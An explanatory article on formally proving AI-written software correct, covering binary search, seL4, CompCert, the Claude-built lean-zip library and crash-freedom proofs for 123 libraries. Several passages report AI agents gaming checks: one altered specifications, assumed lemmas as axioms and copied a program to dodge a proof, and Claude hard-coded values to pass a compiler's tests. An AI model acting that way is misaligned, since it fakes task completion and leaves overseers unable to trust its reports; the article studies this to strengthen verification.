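# Proving AI-written software correct: whole programs, subroutines and approximate properties

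## What a proof about a program says, and what it takes on trust

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated requirement. Programmers mostly rely on testing, which means running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. A proof covers every input within the scope of the requirement, including those nobody thought to try. Formal verification dates from the 1960s but long remained a specialty, because people had to write the proofs by hand and a proof was often many times the length of the program. This is changing because AI systems now write more code than people can carefully review and have also become good at writing proofs, so one system can supply both a program and a proof that it meets its requirement.

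A program can be proved correct only against a specification, which is a precise statement, in logic, of what the program must do or must never do. A specification for a single routine usually has a precondition, which the caller must ensure holds when the routine starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when the routine returns. A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check each step. People write and check these proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq).

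A routine is partially correct if its postcondition holds whenever it starts with its precondition true and finishes. It is totally correct if it also always finishes. A program that loops forever on every input is therefore partially correct for any specification.

### Binary search, proved and then broken

Binary search looks for a value, the key, in a sorted array. It inspects the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats. With an array `a` of `n` elements at positions 0 to n − 1, the routine is:

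```
lo = 0
hi = n - 1
while lo <= hi:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2          # rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:    lo = mid + 1
    elif a[mid] > key:  hi = mid - 1
    else:               return mid
return -1
```

The precondition is that the array is in ascending order, meaning a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever i < j. The postcondition is that if the routine returns a position r, then a[r] = key, and that it returns −1 only if the key occurs nowhere in the array. Without the condition on −1, a routine that always returned −1 would satisfy the specification.

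Loops are the hard part of such proofs because nobody knows in advance how many passes a loop will make. The standard solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after every pass, so it still holds when the loop ends. Here the invariant is that lo ≥ 0 and hi ≤ n − 1, that every element left of lo is smaller than the key, and that every element right of hi is larger.

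Before the first pass, no element lies outside the range from lo to hi, so the invariant holds trivially. Suppose it holds at the start of a pass, with lo ≤ hi. The average of two integers, rounded down, lies between them, so lo ≤ mid ≤ hi and the routine reads a position inside the array. If a[mid] is smaller than the key, so is everything to its left, because the array is sorted, and moving lo to mid + 1 keeps the invariant true. If a[mid] is larger, a symmetric argument applies to hi. If the two are equal, the routine returns mid, which satisfies the postcondition. If the loop ends without returning, lo is greater than hi, so every position lies left of lo or right of hi. The invariant then implies that the key is not in the array, and −1 is the correct answer.

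So far this proves partial correctness. For total correctness, count the positions from lo to hi. Each pass that does not return removes at least one of them, and the count cannot fall below zero, so the loop stops. (At most half survive each pass, so two billion elements need no more than 31 passes.)

Every step of this argument is sound for integers of unlimited size. Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits and a maximum of 2,147,483,647, and a sum past that limit wraps round to a negative number. If lo is 1,500,000,000 and hi is 2,000,000,000, the sum should be 3,500,000,000 but comes out as −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, so the routine tries to read an element at a negative position. In a search of 2,000,000,001 elements for a key in the upper half, the sum already overflows on the second pass.

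Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a binary search that he had proved correct and tested. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it had this fault, which had gone unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had put the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The fault needs an array of roughly a billion elements, which was infeasible in the 1980s. Computing mid as lo + (hi − lo)/2 fixes it, because 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi and so no intermediate result can exceed hi. Bloch's first fix for C relied on the result of signed overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined, and was corrected in 2008.

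Bentley's reasoning was correct for ideal integers. The step that fails on a real machine is the seemingly obvious one, that the average of lo and hi lies between them. A proof is about a model, here a model of arithmetic, and it applies to the running program only as far as the model matches the machine. If the model had used 32-bit integers, that step would have required a proof that lo + hi stays under the limit, and no such proof exists. Bloch concluded that programmers must test as well as prove. That is sound advice, but a more direct solution is to include the machine's arithmetic in the model, as later verification projects did. It is then still necessary to ask whether the compiler and the processor behave as the proof assumes.

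### Why no tool can simply decide

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a general tool that could replace proof by answering yes or no about any program. The theorem applies to every property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can give the right answer about such a property for every program.

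The argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable: no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If a tool could recognise totally correct binary searches, it could solve this problem. For any program P and input x, we could build a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then performs a correct binary search. The new program is totally correct exactly when P stops on x. A tool that recognised partially correct binary searches could also solve the halting problem, because a program that runs P on x and then returns a wrong answer is partially correct exactly when P never stops on x.

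The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs. It still allows procedures that may answer "don't know", and such tools exist, though Spiwack (2026) notes in *Are we formal proofs yet?* that fully automatic methods are necessarily limited both in the properties they can prove and in the programs they can handle. It also allows a proof that comes with one particular program. Checking that proof is a finite, mechanical job, however hard the proof was to find. If the check fails, the proof is invalid, but the program may still be correct.

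### Checking a proof without trusting its author

In Rocq and Lean, a logical statement is a type, roughly in the programmer's sense, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks a proof by confirming that each function in the expression receives arguments of the type it expects.

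Hardly anyone writes such expressions by hand. People use tactics, programs that build the expression for them. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) explains that a Coq tactic may work in any way, even by calling outside software, because the kernel checks the finished expression whatever its source. The same applies to proofs that a language model writes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a 2026 essay, reports that its author had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a 7,800-line proof for one stage of CertiRocq, a verified compiler that people had developed. The work took about four days, while a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. The model made mistakes and sometimes got stuck, but a wrong proof step only wasted time, because the checker rejected it.

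Checking a program instead of trusting its author is an idea much older than language models. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) considers a host computer that must run machine code from a stranger. The host publishes a safety policy, for instance that the code may read only certain memory. A generator turns the code, together with its preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, into a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy. The stranger must prove the formula and send the proof with the code. The host regenerates the formula from the code it received and checks the proof against it. If someone tampers with the code on the way, either the check fails or the altered code is still safe. A successful check guarantees partial correctness, meaning that the program reads only valid memory and, if it stops, its postcondition holds.

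The producer has to find the proof, which can take a great deal of work. The producer may also change the program to make the proof easier, for example by inserting a bounds check before an array access. An AI system that writes code and proof together can do the same, though such changes make the program somewhat slower.

In a later textbook chapter of the same title, Necula set out what the host has to establish: that the proof stays within the permitted rules, that it concerns the policy the host wants to enforce, and that it matches the code that will run. These conditions also matter when a coding agent writes the proofs. Spiwack wrote specifications for a small program that solves logical puzzles and left the code and proofs to an agent. The agent altered specifications, assumed lemmas as axioms instead of proving them, and once copied the entire program to avoid proving a rewritten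 version correct. A kernel alone does not catch these changes, since a proof that uses an extra axiom is still valid given that axiom. Proof assistants can list the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes the assumed lemmas, but somebody has to read the specification to catch changes to it.

The kernel can also be wrong. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a rate of about one critical bug a year in Coq. They argue that the danger to a project like theirs is small, because its developers would not deliberately exploit a bug and are very unlikely to do so by accident in a way that also escapes review and testing. That argument relies on the developers' good faith, but an AI system that keeps trying variants until the checker accepts one may exploit a bug without anyone intending it. A fault in Lean's kernel came to light in July 2026, some months after Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called it virtually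 impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker. One defence is to check each proof with several kernels by different authors, since a disagreement between them can expose a bug. The Lean project hosts kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean for this purpose.

### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for its conclusion to hold of the running program. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, traces the concept to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. It divides the trusted base into formal models of parts of the system, such as the processor; parts with no formal model, often the linker or the operating system; and the tools that check the proofs. The specification is also part of the trusted base, since a program can be proved to meet a wrong specification and still not do what was intended.

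The proof checker is usually the smallest trusted component. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system for proof-carrying code whose entire trusted base, including the logic and the safety policy, was under 2,700 lines. The models are harder to shrink, but engineers can remove the need to trust a component by proving it correct against a simpler description. *Granite* (2026) does this for a processor, replacing trust in the circuit design with trust in a description, about 700 lines long, of what a set of instructions does and what information it may leak. The trusted base also includes models of memory and the outside world, the Rocq kernel, and the program that prints the circuit in a hardware language.

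### seL4 and CompCert

Two projects of the 2000s showed that proof could reach software of practical size. People wrote both the programs and the proofs.

seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. Its developers proved that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes or follows a null pointer, and that every call to it finishes, provided the assumptions of the proof hold. Kleppmann gives the cost as of 2009: 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a person-day for each line of code. Around nine of those years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The work on the C code also exposed 144 defects, after earlier use of the kernel had turned up only 16.

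seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains on trust, including about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code, cache management, and the hardware. The proofs also assume that devices that write to memory directly are absent or well behaved. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing, so it does not rule out leaks through how long an operation takes. For some processors, the compiler no longer has to be trusted, because automatic tools compare the compiled kernel with its C source.

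A proof about source code is worth little if the compiler then mistranslates the code. CompCert, a C compiler, addresses that gap in general. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes its first version. The theorem is that if compilation succeeds and the source program never performs an undefined operation, such as reading outside an array, then the compiled program has the same observable behaviour, meaning that it has the same inputs and outputs and stops if and only if the source program does. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy this theorem, so testing is still needed to show that the compiler is useful. The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, 76 per cent of them proof. Lecture slides in Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* put it at around 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2018. On a small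 set of benchmarks, the compiled code ran 12 per cent slower than code from the standard GCC compiler at its second optimisation level.

One stage of CompCert resembles Necula's scheme on a small scale. The compiler must choose which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers, and the best methods for this are awkward to prove correct. Leroy used an unproved method and proved the correctness of a simple checker that inspects each result and aborts the compilation if it finds a conflict.

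CompCert has since gained industrial users. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use for nuclear safety software. Rocq rechecks the proof each time the engineers build CompCert from source, and they avoid compiler extensions that the proof does not cover.

### What testing found at the edges

If the proofs are good, any remaining bugs should be in the trusted base. Most of the bugs testers have found were there.

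In 2011 a team reported that Csmith, a generator of random C programs, had found 325 bugs in eleven compilers. In CompCert it found six that silently produced wrong code, all in a front end that the proof did not then cover. Two more came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits on the real one; the assembler rejected the faulty output. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, though it found many in those of all the other compilers. After repairs, about six processor-years of further testing found no case of CompCert's development version producing wrong code.

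Later experience with CompCert fits the same pattern. Monniaux and Boulmé found no reported problem in the proved parts. Most bugs were in the last step, which expands and prints assembly instructions. One of these made the compiler emit wrong code for some memory copies on four processor families. A subtler kind of bug had not yet done any harm. The model omitted the fact that certain instructions overwrite certain registers, so a programmer could have added a new optimisation, proved it fully correct, and still shipped a compiler that generated wrong code.

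In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. They found 16 bugs, of which eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. One server crashed because its developers had assumed that a single read from the network always delivers a whole request. Another system accepted duplicate packets and so let old data overwrite new. Two of the tool bugs could make the verifier pass incorrect programs. The team worked for more than eight months and searched specifically for errors in the proved protocols, but found none. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the search could have missed errors. Still, distributed protocols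 are hard to get right, and mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs.

### Kinds of claim

seL4 and CompCert are examples of whole-program proofs, which cover every run of a complete program or library. Such a proof may establish functional correctness, meaning that the program returns exactly the output its specification demands, or a single narrower property. A common one is crash freedom: no covered input makes the program crash or touch memory it should not. A program can be free of crashes and still return wrong answers.

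The proof about binary search is a subroutine proof. It applies only when the caller meets the precondition that the array is sorted. A result about the whole program also requires a proof that every caller sorts the array first.

Exact correctness is the wrong requirement for some software. A numerical routine has to round, and a random sampler has no single right output. The specification for such software states an approximate property, which is a bound on an error, a probability or a rate. For example, it may require the computed value to lie within a given distance of the true one. A proof of such a bound is as exact as any other proof.

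All of these are formal proofs about every run that the specification covers. A computational proof is a short certificate that a given program, on given inputs, produced a given output in a single run. A cheater can forge it only with very small probability or infeasible effort. The certificate does not show that the program is correct. If Bentley's routine, run with 32-bit integers, searched a two-billion-element array for a key in the upper half, a valid certificate could confirm that the machine had followed the program and computed a negative midpoint.

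## A compression library written and proved by AI agents

In early 2026 Anthropic's model Claude rewrote zlib, a C library that a great many programs use to compress data, in the language of the proof assistant Lean. It then proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. The new library's name is lean-zip. Kim Morrison, a research software engineer, ran the experiment at the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and is the organisation's chief architect, reported it in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*

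De Moura describes four steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format, which passed the C library's existing tests. Claude then stated the implementation's main properties as theorems and proved them. The last step, writing a faster version and proving it equal to the readable one, was still under way. Claude had no special training in theorem proving. De Moura calls the human guidance minimal but doesn't list what Morrison told the model.

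The number of agents is uncertain. De Moura refers to one agent, while Kiran Gopinathan, who later tested the library, says there were ten in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The larger figure may come from a different project. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), de Moura writes that ten Claude agents built Radix, a small verified programming language of about 7,400 lines, in a weekend. Neither account of lean-zip states the project's duration, cost or number of lines, so readers cannot compare the effort with the half person-day per line that seL4 took.

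In a doctoral thesis, Senjak (2018) had already formalised the compression format inside zlib files in Coq and proved that a compressor and a decompressor for it were inverses of each other. Senjak knew of no earlier proof, and had particular trouble with memory use and running time. lean-zip was new in that a general-purpose AI system did most of the work.

### The round-trip theorem

Write d for the original data, |d| for its length in bytes and ℓ for the compression level. The main theorem, as de Moura first published it, is that for every d and every ℓ:

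```
if |d| < 2^30, then decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok(d)
```

The "ok" marks success. The decompressor therefore has to return exactly the original data and may not report an error instead.

Users normally choose a level from 0 to 9. Level 0 does not compress at all, and higher levels take more time to produce a smaller result. The theorem holds for any one-byte ℓ, from 0 to 255, so callers don't need to check the level.

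The limit of 2^30 bytes, or one gibibyte, comes from the way Claude dealt with loops, not from the format. A common method in Lean is to give a function "fuel", a counter that falls by one at each step, and to stop the function when the counter reaches zero, even if it hasn't finished. This guarantees that the function terminates, but the proof must then show that the fuel lasts long enough. Claude chose enough fuel for anything under a gibibyte. De Moura expected that a human engineer would have removed the limit.

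The fixed limit has since gone. It still appears in de Moura's slides of 8 May 2026, *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and AI Collaboration*. In slides from June on the website of Lean, the decompressor takes a second argument m, the largest output that the caller will accept:

```
if |d| ≤ m, then decompress(compress(d, ℓ), m) = ok(d)
```

A caller can make m as large as necessary, so this version covers data of every length. The argument also lets the caller stop a small malicious file from expanding until it fills the computer's memory.

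### What a round trip leaves open

A library could satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. If compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, the round trip would succeed. DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib files, allows this because it has a type of block that holds raw data. The standard, which Project Nayuki reproduces, limits such a block to 65,535 bytes, so a library that used only these blocks would turn a file of 1,048,576 bytes into 17 blocks, each with a five-byte header. With six more bytes for the zlib wrapper, the output would be 91 bytes longer than the original, and the theorem would still hold at every level.

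Requiring the output to be shorter than the input would not help, since no compressor can shorten every input. There are 2^n different strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one. A compressor that shortened every n-bit string would have to give two of them the same output, and no decompressor could recover both. A sensible size requirement has to concern particular kinds of data or a single stage of the method. For example, one could prove that the compressor always picks the shortest possible code for a given set of symbol frequencies.

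The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the compressed files follow the standard format. If the compressor flipped every bit of its output and the decompressor flipped them back, the round trip would succeed, but no other program could read the files. The round trip would also succeed if both halves misread the standard in the same way. And the theorem covers the decompressor only on files that lean-zip produced, so it doesn't guarantee correct behavior on files from other compressors, or on damaged or malicious files.

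lean-zip relied on the existing test suite to check compatibility with other software. De Moura writes that passing it confirmed "behavioral equivalence" with the C library, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from any finite set of tests. Speed and compression ratio were also left to measurement. None of the theorems that de Moura or Gopinathan describes bounds either one, and the repository has a benchmark program that times compression and decompression on constant, repeating and pseudo-random data.

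The theorem covers a pair of functions written in Lean, but an early version of the project's README, kim-em's *lean-zip*, documents separate functions that pass the data to the original C library. Anyone who followed those instructions got ordinary, unproved zlib.

### How the proof works

DEFLATE first replaces repeated data with references to earlier copies. It can encode "abcabcabc" as the letters a, b and c followed by an instruction to go back three bytes and copy six. It then applies Huffman coding, which gives common symbols short bit patterns and rare symbols long ones. A block may use a fixed code table from the standard, include its own table, or store the data uncompressed.

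*Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a set of instructions for coding agents from Morrison's account, describes how to prove a round trip for such a format. The proof begins with the compressor. Its output, read as bits, is the content followed by fewer than eight bits of padding to fill the last byte. If the content takes 21 bits, for instance, the padding is three zeros.

The decoder must not mistake this padding, or whatever follows it, for data. This requires a lemma about every part of the decoder. Suppose that a part f, given the bits b, returns a result r and leaves some bits unread. Writing ++ for joining two sequences end to end, the lemma is:

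```
if f(b) = (r, rest), then f(b ++ s) = (r, rest ++ s)
```

In words, adding extra bits s to the end of the input changes only what is left over. An agent proves this first for reading single bits, then for symbols, code tables and whole blocks, each time using the lemma for the smaller part. Next it shows that the decoder stops with only the padding unread, so the program can find the checksum that follows. Each compression method has its own round-trip theorem, and the theorem for all levels is proved by applying the one for the method each level uses.

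The lemma about extra bits goes somewhat beyond the round trip because it applies to any input the decoder accepts, including files from other compressors. It still does not show that the decoder follows the standard. De Moura also reports round-trip proofs for DEFLATE data without a wrapper and for gzip, which wraps the same compressed data differently. Gopinathan adds that the proofs cover Huffman coding and CRC-32, the checksum in gzip files.

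The notes also describe how to make a program faster without repeating the whole proof. A fast loop usually collects its results in an array, while the simple version builds a list by calling itself. The agent proves that fast(x, a) = a ++ simple(x), where a is what the array already holds and x is the remaining input. The round-trip theorem for the simple version then also holds for the fast one.

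These instructions are detailed enough to warn about two simplification rules that send Lean into an endless loop if an agent applies them together. No matter who wrote them, an agent that reads them starts with a plan for the proof, so the phrase "minimal guidance" needs qualifying.

Lean-zip has inspired at least one imitation. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. One of Zstandard's methods uses a table of states. Each state stands for a symbol, and the decoder reads a few bits to find the next state. Language models proved four properties of every table that the program builds: it has the right size, each symbol has the right number of states, every next state exists, and every state can be reached from exactly one of each symbol's states. In an example with 16 states, one symbol's five states lead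 to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, which cover all 16 without overlap.

These properties, unlike a round trip, do not depend on a matching compressor. Several models could prove them in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription's quota. The models had to rewrite the table-building code to make it easier to reason about, and the finished decoder was ten times slower than the standard zstd program. Lean-zip had its own Zstandard support, which has since moved to a separate library. kim-em's *lean-zstd* contains a decompressor written in Lean, with its own correctness proofs.

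### 105 million attempts to break it

In April 2026 Gopinathan had a Claude agent test lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. Gopinathan first deleted all theorems, specifications and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Gopinathan also removed the links to the C library. This left the Lean code for DEFLATE, gzip, and ZIP and tar archives.

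The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, starting from 359 sample files. They tested compression, the decompression of gzip and raw DEFLATE data, and the extraction of ZIP, tar and compressed tar archives. The agent also built the program with run-time checks for memory errors and undefined behaviour, used a separate memory checker and two tools that search source code for likely faults, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. Four inputs crashed the program in 105,823,818 runs, and Gopinathan describes two underlying faults.

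The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, because each array has a 24-byte header. It computed this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps round at 2^64, so for n = 2^64 − 1 it reserved only 23 bytes. Reading a file into the array could then overwrite the memory beyond them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug by giving the largest possible number as its compressed size. Bentley's binary search also failed because a sum overflowed.

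Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this fault. It does not refute the round-trip theorem, which is about ideal byte arrays, but it was in the trusted base, so a program with a valid proof could still have corrupted its own memory. Lean's release notes for version 4.29.1 (2026), dated 14 April, record a fix. The developers also added checks to related code, so that any similar overflow will stop the program before it damages memory.

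The other fault was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives, which had no proofs. The code took the compressed size from the file's header and tried to read that much data without checking the size against the file's length. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program makes this check and handles such a file without crashing. The attack on the runtime used the same unchecked size, so the check would have stopped both attacks on lean-zip.

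Gopinathan places both faults outside the proved code, although the post's title suggests a flaw in the proof. The agent found no memory errors or undefined behaviour in the proved code, which Gopinathan likens to the Csmith tests of CompCert.

The memory safety comes mostly from the Lean language, since the round-trip theorem does not cover malicious files. A Lean program that reads an array element directly must include a proof that the position exists. For example, ImperialViolet's decoder has a two-line proof that a block is not empty before the program reads its first byte. The fuzzing is also weak evidence that the decompressor's output is correct. The tools tested for crashes and memory errors, so a decompressor that misread a valid file without causing either would have passed.

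Proofs about compiled machine code can remove the need to trust the compiler and runtime. Carlsson and Rönning pursued this for an earlier compressor in *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL*, using CakeML, a verified compiler.

### De Moura's proposal to rebuild basic software

De Moura sees lean-zip as a first step towards rebuilding the world's basic software with proofs. The plan covers cryptography, core libraries, storage engines such as the database SQLite, network protocols, and compilers and runtimes. The overflow Gopinathan found is a good reason to include compilers and runtimes.

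De Moura argues that code review was never very reliable, even before AI outpaced it. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed private data, went unnoticed for two years. Testing is a poor substitute, because an AI system can fit its code to the tests, as Claude did when it hard-coded values in an unverified C compiler. Someone who tampered with a model could also design bugs that known tests would miss. A proof against an independent specification avoids both problems, and de Moura thinks AI has removed the main objection to proofs, which was the work they took.

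The specifications could be programs. A person and an AI system would write a slow version that is obviously correct, and the AI system would write a fast version and prove that it agrees with the slow one. De Moura also wants the proof checker to be open source and independent of the company that supplies the AI, to avoid a conflict of interest.

De Moura has an interest in the outcome too, since he created Lean and works for Amazon Web Services. According to Lean FRO's *About* page, Amazon's automated reasoning group made the largest donation in the organisation's history in July 2026. De Moura does acknowledge in the essay that something better than Lean may come along, and that zlib, which processes data in sequence and has a clear published standard, is simpler than a database or a distributed system.

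De Moura claims in the essay that components proved against a shared specification will be correct when combined. In the discussion that the user regulator opened on the forum Lobsters, a commenter objected that proved components often fail when combined, because each can meet its own specification while together they violate a property of the whole system.

Compression itself provides an example. Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length, and compression makes the length depend on the content. If an attacker can insert a guess into a message that also contains a secret, a correct guess repeats part of the secret, so the message compresses to a shorter length. In 2012 Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong used this effect, in an attack named CRIME, to steal login cookies from encrypted web traffic. A system that combined a proved compressor with a proved cipher would be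 just as vulnerable. De Moura's condition that the specification be shared partly addresses this, because the proof would fail if the specification required secrecy for the whole system, but someone would still have to think of including that requirement.

Another commenter on Lobsters had seen people use AI to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems, and then prove the wrong theorems. For example, they would define "valid" as "P or Q" and prove that anything with neither P nor Q is not valid, which follows from the definition and shows nothing about the system.

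A commenter in the Hacker News thread *When AI writes the software, who verifies it?* pointed out that verification needs an existing definition of "correct", which genuinely new software lacks. Zlib had one in its published standard and test suite. De Moura accepts this point when he predicts that engineers will spend more of their time writing specifications, which is the hard part.

ImperialViolet is enthusiastic about proofs that take little effort to produce, but questions whether the approach will work for large systems. When a program's types carry detailed guarantees, a small change can force changes throughout the code, and in a large system the proofs may become more than current models can handle. Lean-zip is a single library with a stable specification, so it provides little evidence on this question.

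## Crash freedom proved for the compiled code of 123 libraries

In a larger experiment in October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, used Claude to prove that 239 test programs, which exercise 123 open-source libraries, never crash on any input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs for these human-written libraries and repaired code where it found bugs. Crash freedom is a weaker property than lean-zip's round trip because it sets no condition on the output, but it covers damaged and malicious files, which the round-trip theorem leaves out.

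Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the reason for the project. AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software, so the usual defences no longer suffice and developers need a way to prove that bugs are absent.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each has at least one harness, a short program that passes a string of bytes from the fuzzer to some part of the library.

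People who write a harness expect it to finish normally on any input, and that expectation is already a specification. But the fuzzer can check it only on the inputs it tries. For example, the 105 million runs against lean-zip were too few to cover all of the roughly 4.3 billion four-byte inputs.

An invented example shows how to turn such a test into a theorem. The routine below records the position of every line break in a file, and the harness simply calls it:

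```
index_lines(data, size):
    count = 0                          # a 16-bit number
    for i = 0 to size - 1:
        if data[i] is a line break:  count = count + 1
    table = allocate(4 * count)        # four bytes per position
    k = 0
    for i = 0 to size - 1:
        if data[i] is a line break:
            table[k] = i
            k = k + 1
    free(table)

harness(data, size):
    index_lines(data, size)
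    exit normally
```

If a fuzzer tries a thousand files and sees no crash, then the harness exits normally on those thousand files. The theorem makes the same claim about every file below a size limit. Write P for the compiled program and |d| for the length of the input d:

```
for every byte string d with |d| < 64 MB:
    P, started on input d, exits normally after finitely many steps,
    and no step makes an invalid memory access or fails an assertion
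```

An assertion is a condition the programmer writes into the code, and the program stops if it is false. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property Claude proved as the compiled program exiting normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. If the formal statement matches that wording, it also rules out endless loops.

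A machine model defines what a "step" is. It describes the state of the computer (the memory, the processor's registers and the address of the next instruction) and specifies how each instruction changes that state. Anthropic and Theorem used a model of RISC-V, a processor design with an open and comparatively small instruction set. Programs also depend on the operating system for input and memory, so the model includes the relevant behaviour of Linux and gives each program a fixed amount of memory.

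The specification has to define memory errors separately, because a processor doesn't track where one array ends and the next begins. When a program writes just past the end of an array, the processor often carries out the write and continues, so the program damages some of its own data without crashing.

To prove the theorem for the example, Claude would need an invariant for each loop. The invariant is that the number of line breaks so far equals count in the first loop and k in the second. When the routine is about to write a position, k does not yet include the current line break, so k is less than the total. If count is the total, then k < count and every write falls inside the table.

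The invariant of the first loop is false, because adding one to a 16-bit count of 65,535 takes it back to zero. Given a file of 65,536 line breaks, the routine allocates an empty table and then writes 65,536 positions into it. That file is only 64 KB long, a thousandth of the limit, so the theorem is false too. A fuzzer could easily miss this bug, because it would have to produce tens of thousands of line breaks in one file, and fuzzers tend to favour short inputs, which run faster. A proof attempt fails at the step where count might wrap round.

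A wider counter makes the invariant true, but the proof then fails at another point. A file of almost 64 MB containing only line breaks needs a table of almost 256 MB. If the program has less memory than that, the allocation fails and the routine writes to a table that doesn't exist, so the routine must also check for a failed allocation. With both changes the theorem is true, and Claude would have to prove it about the recompiled program.

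Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked each one against the stated property. Accounts differ on who wrote the specifications. EconoTimes attributes them to Anthropic, while RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, credits Claude with turning the fuzz tests into specifications. Who wrote them matters less here than it would if each library had needed its own definition of correct behaviour, because the required outcome is nearly the same for every harness and a person can inspect its general form once.

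### Bugs, repairs and the size of the proofs

The project found hundreds of bugs that tests had missed, some for years. RBC-Ukraine lists five, including an underflow that could make a decompressor write outside its memory. Underflow is the reverse of the overflow in the example. Subtracting one from an unsigned counter at zero gives the largest number the counter can hold, so a program that counts down its remaining space may keep writing after the space runs out.

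Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Ordinary fuzzing would probably miss it, because libFuzzer, a widely used fuzzer, by default aborts any run that uses more than 2 GB. A third bug made a program read outside its memory only after a particular sequence of operations on open files. The other two were a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser, and a logic error that let someone bypass a restriction on loading files. Code can be crash-free and still contain that logic error, so either a harness contained an assertion about it or Claude noticed it while working on the code.

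Claude repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs. Those proofs apply only to the repaired code, so a user is no safer until the library's maintainers accept the patch and the user installs it. The patches also need review. In the example, a patch that rejected every file with more than 65,535 lines or deleted the whole body of index_lines would make the theorem true, but neither patch would let a user index a longer file.

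The figure of 239 excludes the programs that Claude tried without success. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the specifications it could not prove, the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and some previously unpublished trusted components. It has invited others to check them. The article does not list proofs about repaired code among these materials, perhaps because a patch can show attackers where an unrepaired library is vulnerable.

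The work took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. Much of the difference arises because seL4's developers proved a more demanding property, that their kernel did only what a detailed specification allowed. The Anthropic report also has 15 authors, including Dino Distefano, Nickolai Zeldovich and Jason Gross, who had all worked on verification for years. A team without such people might need longer. Anthropic expects costs to fall as models improve and new proofs reuse parts of old ones.

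The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The average for each of the 239 programs is about 750,000 lines, more than three times the length of the whole seL4 proof in 2009. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, however, because a proof about machine code has to cover every instruction and there is little need for a model's proofs to be short.

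Nobody will read all 180 million lines of proof, which would take more than five years without a break at one line a second. The result therefore depends entirely on the kernel, the machine model and the statement of the theorem, which are small enough for people to examine.

### Why the proofs are about machine code

Most verification projects prove properties of source code, which has named variables, types and visible loops. A compiler removes all of these, so a proof about its output is longer and harder to organise. Anthropic and Theorem accepted the extra work so that their proofs would not depend on the compiler being correct. If the compiler mistranslates a library in a way that could cause a crash, the proof about the compiled program fails.

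A verified compiler such as CompCert removes much of the same risk, but Monniaux and Boulmé point out that errors could still enter through its model of C, whose rules are complicated and leave many cases undefined. A proof about machine code needs a model of the processor but not of C.

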